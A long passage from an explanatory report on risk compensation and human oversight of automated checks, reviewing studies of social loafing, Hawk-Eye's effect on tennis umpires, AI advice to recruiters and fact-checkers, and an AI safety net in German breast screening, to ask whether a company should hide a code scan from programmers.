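A scan prevents harm to customers altogether, as brakes can prevent a crash, but the programmer rarely notices it working, just as a driver rarely notices a steering column built to soften a crash. Most of the unnoticed measures in these studies only soften crashes, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a safeguard prevents accidents without people noticing.

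### Do people restore the same level of risk?

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim than Peltzman did. Under his theory of risk homeostasis, people adjust their behaviour to return to the level of risk they are willing to accept, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. In Evans's notation, f is then always −1 in the long run, so safer roads and cars have no lasting effect on accidents unless people also become less willing to take risks.

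Supporters often cite Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Building Speed reports that insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks before returning to normal, and that deaths were back at their old level within two years. Drivers seem to have been more careful while the roads felt unfamiliar. This shows that people respond to perceived danger, as weaker theories also predict, but it doesn't show that they restore exactly the same risk.

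Other evidence does not fit well with the claim that people keep their risk at a fixed level. Americans were more than ten times as likely to die per mile travelled in 1921 as in 1988, and some rural roads were more than nine times as deadly per mile as urban motorways. The theory concerns risk per hour, but converting these figures to hourly risk would still leave large differences. When some US states repealed their motorcycle helmet laws, deaths rose about as much as engineers would expect. If riders had been keeping their risk constant, they should have become more careful.

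Defenders can reply that people keep the risk they feel constant, not the risk they face. This claim is harder to disprove because nobody has a good way to measure the level of risk people are aiming for. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* separates the two ideas, and its findings on how close people stand to someone in a mask suggest that compensation is partial at best.

In Wilde's theory, people learn about risk partly from the accidents that happen, so they could respond to a safeguard they have never heard of. Ordinary drivers seldom crash and are unlikely to notice a small fall in the national death rate, but a software team may know exactly how many defects reached customers last month. If a hidden scan halves that number, programmers might conclude that they can safely read code faster.

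### What carries over to AI

Nearly all these studies compare people who have a visible safeguard with people who have none. This comparison can show how much of the safeguard's benefit people offset by taking more risks, but not how much of that offset would disappear if they didn't know about the safeguard. To measure that, researchers would need to give two groups the same protection and tell only one group about it.

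A Canadian experiment by Grant and Smiley, which Vrolix reviews, comes closest to testing how knowing about a safeguard changes behaviour. In it, 81 people tried anti-lock or ordinary brakes and practised either normal or hard braking. Those who had seen how much control anti-lock brakes provide drove faster round a curve, accelerated faster and pressed the brake pedal harder than those who had not. Pressing hard is the correct way to use anti-lock brakes in an emergency, so the demonstration made people bolder but may also have helped them use the safeguard properly. It gave them practice as well as information, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to what they knew.

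Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, kept protection constant in a different way. They mounted an eye tracker on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap and told participants that the headgear was only there to hold it. The tasks took place in a laboratory and involved no physical danger, so the helmet gave no protection. Even so, people wearing it scored higher on measures of risk-taking and sensation seeking. If this result holds more widely, programmers could become less careful when a company hides a scan but still shows them a reassuring green tick.

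Hedlund's other conditions suggest that programmers would compensate for a scan they knew about, because they have deadlines and usually nobody controls how closely they read. But people can also respond to safety measures by taking more care. In research that de la Garza and colleagues describe, pizza-delivery drivers at one shop helped set a goal of stopping completely at 80% of junctions, while managers at another shop imposed the same goal. Both groups met it, but only the drivers who helped set it also began to use their indicators and seat belts more. Programmers might therefore stay more careful if their company involves them in choosing a scan than if it simply announces one, though the pizza study did not test backstops.

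The closest comparison with reading code may be adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front and can save the driver attention as well as time. Rudin-Brown and Parker asked 18 drivers on a test track to react when the brake lights of the car ahead came on. With the system running, they reacted within a safe time about a third less often. In a simulator study by Nilsson, drivers using the system hit a stationary queue of cars more often than drivers without it. Those using it knew it had limits but had trouble recognising when they needed to take over. So telling programmers what a scan misses may not be enough to make them catch those defects themselves.

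## What people do when they know someone or something else is also checking

Psychologists in Berlin have run experiments that come close to giving two groups the same protection and telling only one of them about it. They tell some participants that a partner is doing the same checks, and others that they are working alone. The teamwork is often staged on unconnected computers, so both groups have the same task and the same real protection. Any difference in effort beyond chance then comes from what the participants believe. Someone who thinks they are working alone is in the same position as someone with a hidden backstop, because neither has a reason to rely on help.

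These experiments test for social loafing, which older research gave good reason to expect. People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope in a group than alone. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a 1989 experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as individuals at spotting brief flashes on a screen. But people can also try harder in a group, for example when they want to outdo a partner or make up for a weak one.

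### Watching the same machine

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports an experiment in which 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated control room in a chemical plant. Two of their three tasks kept them busy with arithmetic and valves. The third was to watch an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers and proposed what to do. Participants could accept a diagnosis or check it by opening the two raw readings behind it.

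The researchers told half of the participants that each was in sole charge. They introduced each of the others to a partner at the next desk and told them that both were responsible for watching the automation. If one partner caught an error, the catch would count for both, but the other would receive no alert. The researchers also said they would evaluate only the team's performance.

People who believed they were alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner checked 85. The gap tended to widen during the 48 minutes, because those working alone checked slightly more over time and those with a partner slightly less. Yet the two groups reported similar motivation.

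Two partners together checked 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone. If both had kept checking at the solo rate, independently of each other, they would have covered about 137. Adding a partner therefore produced about 13 more checks instead of 25, roughly half the expected gain. With so few participants, the true fraction could be much higher or lower. The automation never failed during the experiment, so the lost checks did not lead to any missed errors.

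Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, measured missed errors in two experiments with a similar design. People who had a partner and expected to be evaluated only as a team made fewer checks and found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even the combined results of two partners were no better than those of one person.

Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who supposed that each extra person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. On that assumption, a team of two or three would still be more reliable than one person, but a larger team would not.

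Skitka's own experiment found no benefit from a second person either. She had 48 students fly a simulated aircraft alone and another 96 fly it in pairs. An automated aid announced events that needed a response, but it failed to announce six of them and gave six wrong instructions. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions, and having a co-pilot made no significant difference to either number. Loafing is only one possible explanation, because Skitka didn't measure how often people looked at the instruments, and the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to work through.

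She tried several remedies at the same time. Telling crews that they must verify the aid's instructions had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Crews who were taught about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions than crews given the usual training (2.59 versus 3.84), but they missed just as many unannounced events. So if a company announces a scan and asks its programmers to keep reading carefully, the request may have little effect.

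### Telling people how they did

Expecting individual feedback was a much better remedy. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, some of the people with a partner expected feedback on their own performance. They checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and two partners now did better than one person. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had already found with 46 participants that the same expectation reduced loafing. The feedback was due only after the task, so expecting it must have been enough to change how people worked.

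These participants knew about the other checker and still took care. With feedback, a miss has personal consequences for the programmer even when someone else catches it. A company with a scan could show each programmer their own misses once a month, because the scan already finds the defects that each programmer approved. But it can't do this while keeping the scan secret, so hiding a backstop rules out one of the better-tested ways to keep people careful.

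Feedback from a researcher has no consequences after the session ends, but programmers may suspect that their manager will use the record to rank them. They might then avoid reviewing difficult changes or argue about what counts as a defect. We cannot tell from the experiments how much of the benefit would remain if they did.

### Checking one after the other

The programmer and the scan work one after the other, as two radiologists may when reading the same mammogram. Cymek (2024) studied this arrangement in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, following two experiments that she and Manzey published in 2022.

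The 2022 experiments again simulated chemical production, and participants did quality control alongside two other tasks. In the first, partners could not see each other's verdicts, and neither the first nor the second checker put in less effort than people working alone. In the other, second checkers saw the verdicts of a first checker who was almost always right. They checked far less than people working alone, found fewer defects, and didn't use the time they saved to do better at their other tasks. Even so, the pairs in both experiments found more defects than a single checker.

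For the 2024 study, Cymek removed the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for a letter E hidden in visual noise, among similar-looking Fs. The images stayed blurred except where the participant moved the mouse, so Cymek could record where people looked and for how long. There were only 36 targets, and the frame around the images changed colour when someone was taking too long.

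In the first of the two experiments, some of the 60 participants worked alone and the others worked in teams of two. Team members were told that two people would inspect the same images, that neither would see the other's results, and that only the combined result would count. They logged in jointly with a partner, and their screens were headed "first inspection" or "second inspection". Second inspectors waited about eight minutes for the first images to "arrive". The only things team members didn't know about the other check were their partner's verdicts and how good the partner was.

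Team members did not loaf. They spent an average of 7.7 seconds on each image, compared with 8.0 seconds for people alone, a difference well within chance. Individually, they also found slightly more targets than people alone, though this could be chance too. Together, a pair found 71% of the targets, while two people performing at the solo rate would have found about 64% between them.

If that result holds generally, a company could tell programmers about a scan without reducing their effort, as long as it didn't show them the scan's result for each change. It would then have no reason to hide the scan itself. But Cymek's study had only enough participants to detect large differences between groups, so it could easily have missed a 5 or 10% drop in effort.

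The second experiment, with 57 participants, let second inspectors see their partner's marks. A script actually made these marks. It marked every target in the first three quarters of the session and none of the nine in the last quarter, so second inspectors had to find those without help.

| Who was inspecting | Seconds per image | Targets found in the last quarter, out of 9 | False alarms in the whole session |
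|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second inspector | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Both inspectors together | 16.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors were significantly quicker than first inspectors, but not significantly quicker than people working alone. Much of the gap arose because first inspectors took longer, perhaps because they knew someone would see their marks. The pairs did about as well as those in the first experiment, so withholding the verdicts made little difference to how many targets they caught. Cymek cites a study of Dutch breast screening in which withholding the first radiologist's verdict from the second led to marginally more detected cancers and slightly more false alarms.

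### Why knowing was sometimes enough

The partners in the 2016 control room got no alert when one of them caught the other's error, but they reduced their effort as soon as they knew about each other. The inspectors in Cymek's first mammogram experiment knew as much about each other but did not reduce their effort.

A heavier workload probably makes loafing worse but isn't enough to cause it. People in the control room had two other tasks competing for their attention, but so did participants in the 2022 experiments, who didn't loaf when they couldn't see each other's verdicts.

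Another possibility is that people relax when their own check seems unnecessary. In the control room, one diligent person could verify nearly everything and the automation was almost never wrong, so a second check added little. In the mammogram search, by contrast, a person working alone found only about 40% of the targets and could tell that the task was hard. Earlier research on loafing found that people slack off more on easy tasks, where they feel they are duplicating someone else's work.

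Timing may also matter. When two people watch the same process at once, each can assume the other is looking. People who take turns each have a complete job to finish. Cymek suggests that checkers keep up their effort when they work independently, are paired with a stranger, and receive no information from each other. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most.

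A programmer's situation resembles the mammogram search in that defects are hard to find and the scan runs afterwards. But Cymek's participants didn't know how good their partner was, whereas programmers who have worked with a scan for a year know roughly what it catches. In the model from earlier, how careful programmers are depends on what they believe the scan catches.

Other experiments suggest that people do respond to how good the other checker seems. In a 1997 study by Conte and Jacobs, which Cymek summarises, people reviewed a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable.

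In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) tested whether reputation alone has this effect. Her participants looked for cracks and pores in ultrasonic images of a copper component. She told some second inspectors that their predecessor was highly experienced and told others only that they had a predecessor. She expected the first group to relax but reports that they performed better, while Cymek describes the two groups' detection rates as no different. On either account, being told that their predecessor was experienced did not make inspectors careless, probably because they could see that this colleague had found only 66% of the defects.

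A company could use this openly by regularly showing programmers defects that the scan missed, so that they have less reason to overrate it. Warnings alone may not be enough, since drivers in road studies who knew that cruise control had limits still had trouble recognising when to take over. Bertović's inspectors had more than a warning, because they came across the misses while doing the work.

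### Going first and going second

In both 2022 experiments and both mammogram experiments, where people took turns, those who went first kept up their effort. In another of Bertović's experiments, people who believed someone would repeat their inspection worked as hard as people who believed they were the only inspector.

The clearest loss of effort in these experiments was among second checkers who could see what a reliable partner had already found. Their position is closer to that of a code reviewer who reads an AI system's comments before looking at the code than to that of a programmer whose change will be scanned later. The programmer is a first checker, with a backstop still to come. If reviewers take less care after reading the comments, that is a reason to change when they see them, but it is weak evidence for hiding a scan that runs afterwards.

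The control-room experiments are the main evidence on the other side. The partners in them were backstops for each other, and knowing this was enough to make them less careful. A programmer might also become less careful if reading the change starts to feel like a formality.

Hospitals often require two people to check a dose, but a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce medication errors compared with single checks, according to Human Reliability, a consultancy. Loafing could explain this, but so could busy staff skipping the second check or the poor quality of the available studies.

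### When the other checker is a machine

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the human partner with an industrial robot arm called Panda. Their 42 student participants searched images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The researchers told half of them to double-check Panda's results by finding any defects it missed and removing any incorrect marks. They told the other half that Panda was working separately on different boards. Everyone then watched the robot appear to photograph and inspect some boards.

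The robot's results were scripted so that it marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session and then missed five of the 24 in the last quarter. People checking after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered around 90% of the surface. They also reported similar effort and said they felt responsible for the task.

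The researchers suggest that people working with the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. Studies have similarly found pilots who looked at a display but failed to notice that the aircraft was in the wrong mode. If the researchers are right, a company can't tell whether programmers are still careful by measuring how long they spend on each change. However, the evidence for this is limited to one small experiment, and the difference would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance in a test that allowed for an effect in either direction.

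The robot still helped a great deal. People working alone found about 80% of all defects, so they missed about 19 of the 96. Someone who accepted all of Panda's correct marks and found 3.3 of its five misses would let through only 1.7 defects. Someone who did the same but stayed as attentive as a person working alone would let through 0.8. The drop in attention roughly doubled the number of defects that escaped but offset only about 5% of the benefit of adding the robot, as the model predicts for a very good safeguard.

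Skitka also found that people checked less well with an aid, but the overall result was better. Before the experiment with crews, she asked 80 students to fly the simulated aircraft, half of them with the automated aid. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of them on average, and students without it missed 0.18. Across all 100 events, however, students with the aid responded correctly to 89 and the others to 84.

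She had told the students that the aid was imperfect, and they underestimated it. On average, they believed it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions also tended to follow fewer of them. Students' low opinion of the aid offered some protection, but not enough to make them as attentive as people who had no aid.

People might feel more responsible when their partner is a machine, since they can't easily blame it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged their own responsibility after a team had done something morally wrong. Those paired with an AI rated their responsibility at 47.8 on average, compared with 40.8 for those paired with a person. But the people who worked with Panda also felt responsible and still overlooked more defects, so feeling responsible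 may not make people more attentive.

Nearly all these participants were laboratory volunteers who knew researchers were studying them, which tends to keep people diligent. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* quotes a researcher behind the Panda experiment as saying that motivation tends to fall much more during long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. If that is right, the laboratory results understate how much less careful people become when they know about a backstop.

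### Tennis umpires and Hawk-Eye

Professional tennis provides a test with experienced people, large crowds and a backstop that everyone knew about. Hawk-Eye uses cameras and software to work out where a ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. From 2006, players at top tournaments could challenge an umpire's call, and Hawk-Eye could overrule it. Hawk-Eye had already been recording matches for broadcasters, so *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2025) could compare umpires' calls before and after players gained this right. The paper uses data from 698 men's matches, 109 of them from before the change.

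Umpires made 8% fewer mistakes on balls that landed within 100 millimetres of a line once Hawk-Eye could correct their calls, even though they could have relaxed. After allowing for how close the balls were to the line, the error rate on these calls fell by 1.1 percentage points from 13.9%, which is small enough to be chance. The improvement is clearer for shots other than serves, where mistakes fell by 17%.

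After the change, umpires' error rate on balls that landed less than 20 millimetres outside the line rose by 34%, from about a quarter of calls to about a third, and this was unlikely to be chance. The share of all balls within 20 millimetres of the line that they called in rose from 42.8% to 49%, which also meant they made fewer mistakes on balls that were just in.

The reason seems to be that wrongly calling a ball out became more unpleasant for umpires than wrongly calling it in. When an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, play continues, and a successful challenge gives the point to the right player. A wrong "out" call stops play, which can't be restarted from the same position, so the umpire must either order a replay or give the challenger the point, often with one player furious and the crowd watching the Hawk-Eye result on a large screen.

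Almog and colleagues argue that people's dislike of being publicly corrected can outweigh the temptation to make less effort and let the technology catch their mistakes. They estimate this dislike using a model in which an umpire weighs the effort of paying attention against the unpleasantness of making a mistake. They estimate that an umpire dislikes having Hawk-Eye overturn a wrong "out" call 37% more than making a mistake that stands. A wrong "in" call is about equally unpleasant whether or not Hawk-Eye overturns it. Career worries probably don't explain the difference, because the tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess umpires during the years studied.

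The comparison has no control group and includes only seven tournaments from before the change, so umpires may have improved for other reasons. A senior tennis official told the researchers that the umpires and their training had stayed much the same. The shift towards calling balls in also took more than a year to develop fully, which fits the idea that umpires gradually learned what a successful challenge feels like.

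### Adding embarrassment to the model

The simple model of the programmer can't produce this result. Players challenged fewer than half of the umpires' wrong calls, and a known backstop that catches so few mistakes should make a careful person much less careful. The model assumes that a mistake costs the programmer nothing if the scan catches it. Suppose instead that it costs s, perhaps because colleagues find out. The expected cost, for a programmer who knows the scan's true catch rate, becomes

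e²/2 + (1 − e)[L(1 − b) + sb],

and the programmer chooses care of e = L(1 − b) + sb.

If s is zero, this is the original model. If s equals L, a caught mistake hurts the programmer as much as one that reaches customers, so the programmer is as careful as if the scan were hidden. If s is greater than L, a known scan makes the programmer more careful than no scan would. For example, if L is 0.8, s is 1, and the scan catches half of the defects the programmer misses, disclosing the scan rather than hiding it raises care from 0.8 to 0.9 and reduces harm from 10% to 5%.

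Umpires seem to be in this last position when they call a ball out, and a programmer might be too if a blocked release carries their name. When a scan repairs defects silently, s is close to zero, so a programmer who knows about the scan has the most reason to relax. Whether people become careless therefore depends partly on who finds out that the backstop has acted, and a company can change who finds out without hiding that the backstop exists.

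Embarrassment also has disadvantages. It didn't help umpires with the hardest calls, because they were already concentrating during serves and probably couldn't see much better by trying harder. Their mistakes rose by 23% on serves that landed within 20 millimetres of the line. A programmer could similarly move towards the less embarrassing mistake. The scan can expose a defect the programmer approved but never a harmless change they rejected, so a nervous programmer may start rejecting more changes.

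Other officials have relied more on technology. Almog and colleagues mention a study by Margolin, Reimer and Schaupp (2024), which found that inexperienced football referees treated real-time feedback as a safety net. Almog and colleagues expect free-riding to be a bigger problem when people care more about the final outcome than about their own performance. If so, a programmer who cares only about customers' safety has more reason to rely on a backstop than one who takes pride in never being wrong.

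Relaxing may not matter much if the final outcome is good. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, points out in Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) that the study measures the umpires' performance, not the quality of the decisions after Hawk-Eye has corrected them. He says the corrected decisions are "way better" than before.

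## Withholding the AI's verdict instead of hiding the AI

Tennis umpires make a call before Hawk-Eye can correct it, so they can count on it to fix some of their mistakes but can't copy its answer. A company could blind its programmers in a similar way, by telling them about the AI scan but showing them its verdict only after they have approved or rejected a change. Whether this works better than showing the verdict first depends on how people use the verdict when they see it before deciding.

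### When people see the answer first

In Skitka's flight simulation, part of a research programme she ran with Kathleen Mosier, the automated aid gave its answer first. Students missed many of the events that the aid failed to announce. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they could have caught the errors by checking gauges and a map that they knew were always accurate. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

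Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to follow more of the wrong instructions. The aid also didn't seem to free up attention for anything else. Steering needed the most constant attention, and students with the aid did not steer significantly better than students without it.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attributed errors like these to people withdrawing attention from whatever the automation seems to be handling. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) distinguishes three ways people come to follow wrong advice. Some don't check it. Others check, find evidence against it and trust the aid anyway. Still others look at the evidence without taking it in, as people working with the robot Panda may have done.

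People seem to accept an aid's wrong advice most often because they don't check it. In earlier experiments that Manzey and his co-authors review, participants ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, between 21% and 75% of them accepted it. Most of those who accepted it had not checked it properly. Of the people who did check it fully, only a minority accepted it.

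Withholding the verdict until a person has judged should prevent most of these errors, because the person has no advice to follow during the first look. Errors of omission are harder to prevent. Skitka's students seem to have taken the aid's silence to mean that they had nothing to do. Silence gives no such sign when the verdict always comes later, but someone who expects a verdict may still look less carefully.

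### Can a better AI make people less accurate?

Withholding the verdict also means that people lose whatever they could have learned from it. Two experiments seem to give conflicting results on how much they lose.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 résumés each for a software job, based on mathematical ability alone. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had also tested their maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave recruiters no AI, a weaker AI, a better AI or a nearly perfect one, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. They practised on 12 résumés with feedback, and only the other 32 counted.

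The table shows the results after adjusting for differences between the recruiters:

| AI the recruiter had | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiter | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Better | 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Nearly perfect | Over 99% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better AI "fell asleep at the wheel" and did worse as a result. But their results differed from those of recruiters with the weaker AI by one percentage point, which could easily be chance. On a ten-point scale that also took account of how confident recruiters were, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Recruiters with the better AI also weren't much quicker than those with no AI. The two AI groups differed in effort because recruiters with the weaker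 AI spent longer on each résumé than everyone else, perhaps expecting to find more mistakes.

Recruiters with the better AI would have done best by copying its every recommendation, which would have made them right 85% of the time instead of 74%. Those with the nearly perfect AI also overruled it often enough to lose about 14 percentage points. In Dell'Acqua's theoretical model, distrusting the AI never does harm because anyone who makes the effort gets the right answer, but his recruiters were often wrong despite making the effort.

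In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning $20. They could search the web, and in most versions of the task they also saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024. The researchers calibrated the predictions, so about 70% of the statements given a 70% chance of being true were true.

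Seeing the prediction made people work a little less. They spent 45 seconds on each statement instead of 48, and said they had used outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%. The drop was mostly on statements with confident predictions. People spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it gave a 50% chance of being true. Even so, showing the prediction raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%.

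### Why full disclosure won

Agarwal and his co-authors wanted to find the best way to share work between people and an AI without testing every possibility. They estimated a function V(x), which is the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the AI's probability x that it is true. Someone who copied the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

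When x was 0.5, copying the AI was no better than tossing a coin, but people were right 62% of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by copying the AI. At 0.81, for example, they were right about 79% of the time.

The curve of V(x) was convex, like a bowl, so people do better when they see precise predictions than when they see averages. Suppose the AI gives 42 statements a 24% chance of being true and 58 statements an 81% chance. People who see these figures classify about 73% of the first group and 79% of the second correctly, or about 76 statements in total. If the company instead shows them the average of 57% for all 100 statements, they classify only about 64 correctly.

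A larger drop in effort could have reversed this result. If people had worked hard when the AI was unsure and nearly stopped working when it leaned either way, the curve would have had a hump in the middle. The company could then have done better by blurring some of the predictions to keep people working. The actual drop was too small for that. It reduced the accuracy of people's own judgement by only about 0.1 percentage points overall, though by 2.7 points on statements the AI was confident were false.

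The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. To test its predictions, the researchers ran a second experiment with new participants:

| Who decided | What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | No AI prediction | 68.9% |
| People | The AI's exact prediction | 72.3% |
| People | One of three rough predictions | 72.5% |
| The AI | – | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise | No AI prediction | 74.7% |
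| The AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's exact prediction | 74.9% |

The forecasts for the five arrangements that involved people were all within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error came when people saw no prediction from the AI and did better than forecast, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also easier for people.

Automating the confident cases worked best because people gave their own judgement too much weight. When they said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weigh the AI's prediction properly would add only 0.1 points.

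Withholding the AI's verdict does less harm when the AI decides the easy cases itself. If people decide every case, withholding it loses about 3.5 points. If the AI decides the cases it is confident about, withholding its predictions on the rest loses 0.2 points, which could be chance. A company could then keep people's judgement independent on those remaining cases with almost no loss, because the AI's predictions there would be little help anyway.

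In their August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues repeat the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. With web access, Sol alone classified 86.4% of statements correctly. Accuracy would rise only to 86.7% if people decided the 14% of statements on which they should do better than Sol, and would fall to 83% if they decided every statement after seeing its predictions. Both estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's predictions as they did to GPT-4o's.

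### Why the two experiments differ

In both studies, people did better with an AI than without one, but worse than a good AI would have done alone. The studies disagree about whether a more informative AI can make people less accurate. Dell'Acqua's evidence that it can is weak because he had 162 recruiters after excluding those who failed an attention check, compared with about 3,500 participants in the fact-checking experiments.

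Differences in study design may also matter. Dell'Acqua told recruiters how often their AI was right overall, which did little to help them decide when to work harder. The fact-checkers saw a calibrated probability for each statement and could save their effort for the uncertain ones. They also learned the right answer after every statement, while recruiters got no feedback on the 32 résumés that counted.

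Expertise could be another reason. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker AI, whereas the fact-checkers were amateurs. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. If so, the fact-checking results may not apply to experienced programmers.

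Neither experiment tested having people judge before they see the AI's verdict. Agarwal and colleagues left this out partly because people might exaggerate their answers to influence the final decision. They also calculated that the best possible combination of people's judgements and the AI's predictions would reach 75.3%, hardly more than the 74.9% they achieved. But that calculation used judgements from people who had already seen the AI's prediction, so it does not show what people would add if they worked without it.

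### An alert after the radiologist has judged

Germany's breast screening programme is a large example of an AI giving its verdict after the radiologist. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between 2021 and 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's scans independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague and may recall the woman for more tests.

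The radiologists could choose to read scans in software from a company called Vara, whose AI scores every scan for how suspicious it looks. The AI flags the most suspicious 1.5% of scans, but the radiologist doesn't see the flag before recording a verdict. The software shows an alert only if they call a flagged scan normal. It then marks the suspicious area and prompts them to look again, and they can change their verdict or reject the alert. Vara calls this a "safety net".

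At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of the women:

| Stage | Number of women |
|---|---|
| The AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| A radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Doctors recalled the woman for tests | 541 |
| The tests found cancer | 204 |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, and these 204 cancers made up 12% of the cancers found in this group. Doctors found cancer in 38% of the women they recalled after an accepted alert, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the group. Radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts, so they weren't simply obeying the AI. It will take two to three years of follow-up to find out how many of the rejected alerts were right.

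Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers. That may be slightly too strong, because a second radiologist also read each scan and could have flagged some of the cancers.

The safety net tells people when they may have made a mistake, unlike a scan that silently repairs defects. It also takes up their time, since radiologists typically spent 99 seconds on a scan with an alert and 30 seconds on one that the AI had not classified. As in the model with embarrassment, these consequences may help keep people careful, but they are small, private and much less unpleasant than a tennis player's anger.

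### What the mammography study leaves open

Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, while recalling about the same share of women. But the scans weren't assigned at random. Radiologists chose whether to use Vara's software for each scan, and their worklist already showed which scans the AI had tagged as normal. Some read the tagged scans in Vara's software and switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. The result held up in several checks, but a randomised trial would be more convincing.

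The tags also make it hard to judge the effect of withholding a verdict, because they are verdicts that radiologists see first. The AI tagged more than half of all scans as normal, and radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on each tagged scan. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among about 155,000 tagged scans, while those in the comparison group found 25 among about 107,000, nearly twice the rate. We would expect this difference if the tags made radiologists less careful, but the numbers are small. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled a slightly larger share of women with tagged scans, which does not suggest that they were ignoring those scans.

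The study did not measure whether the safety net made radiologists less careful on the first reading, which is its most important gap for the question of hidden backstops. All the radiologists had learned about the safety net in training, so one in a hurry could call every scan normal and wait for the alerts to show where to look again. Before any alert appeared, radiologists had flagged 44% of the scans that the AI rated highly suspicious. To measure any loss of care, researchers would need to compare that figure with the share flagged by similar radiologists who don't know about the safety net. To find out whether delaying the alerts helps, they would also need a group that sees the same alerts before reading.

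Detecting more cancers does not necessarily improve health, either. Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that may never become dangerous. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Vara employees helped write the paper.

The researchers also estimated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, doctors would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without AI and recalled 15% fewer women. As in the fact-checking experiment, people may add most when the AI handles the cases it is surest about and leaves the rest to them.

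### Planting errors for people to find

An AI that handles most problems well can leave people very few to find, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that it contains no target. A programmer who reviews code from a very good AI could develop the same habit.

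Airports deal with this through threat image projection, in which software adds a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this makes threats seem less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note that many airports also use it to measure how well screeners perform. Screeners can know all about the system without being able to tell which images contain a fake threat.

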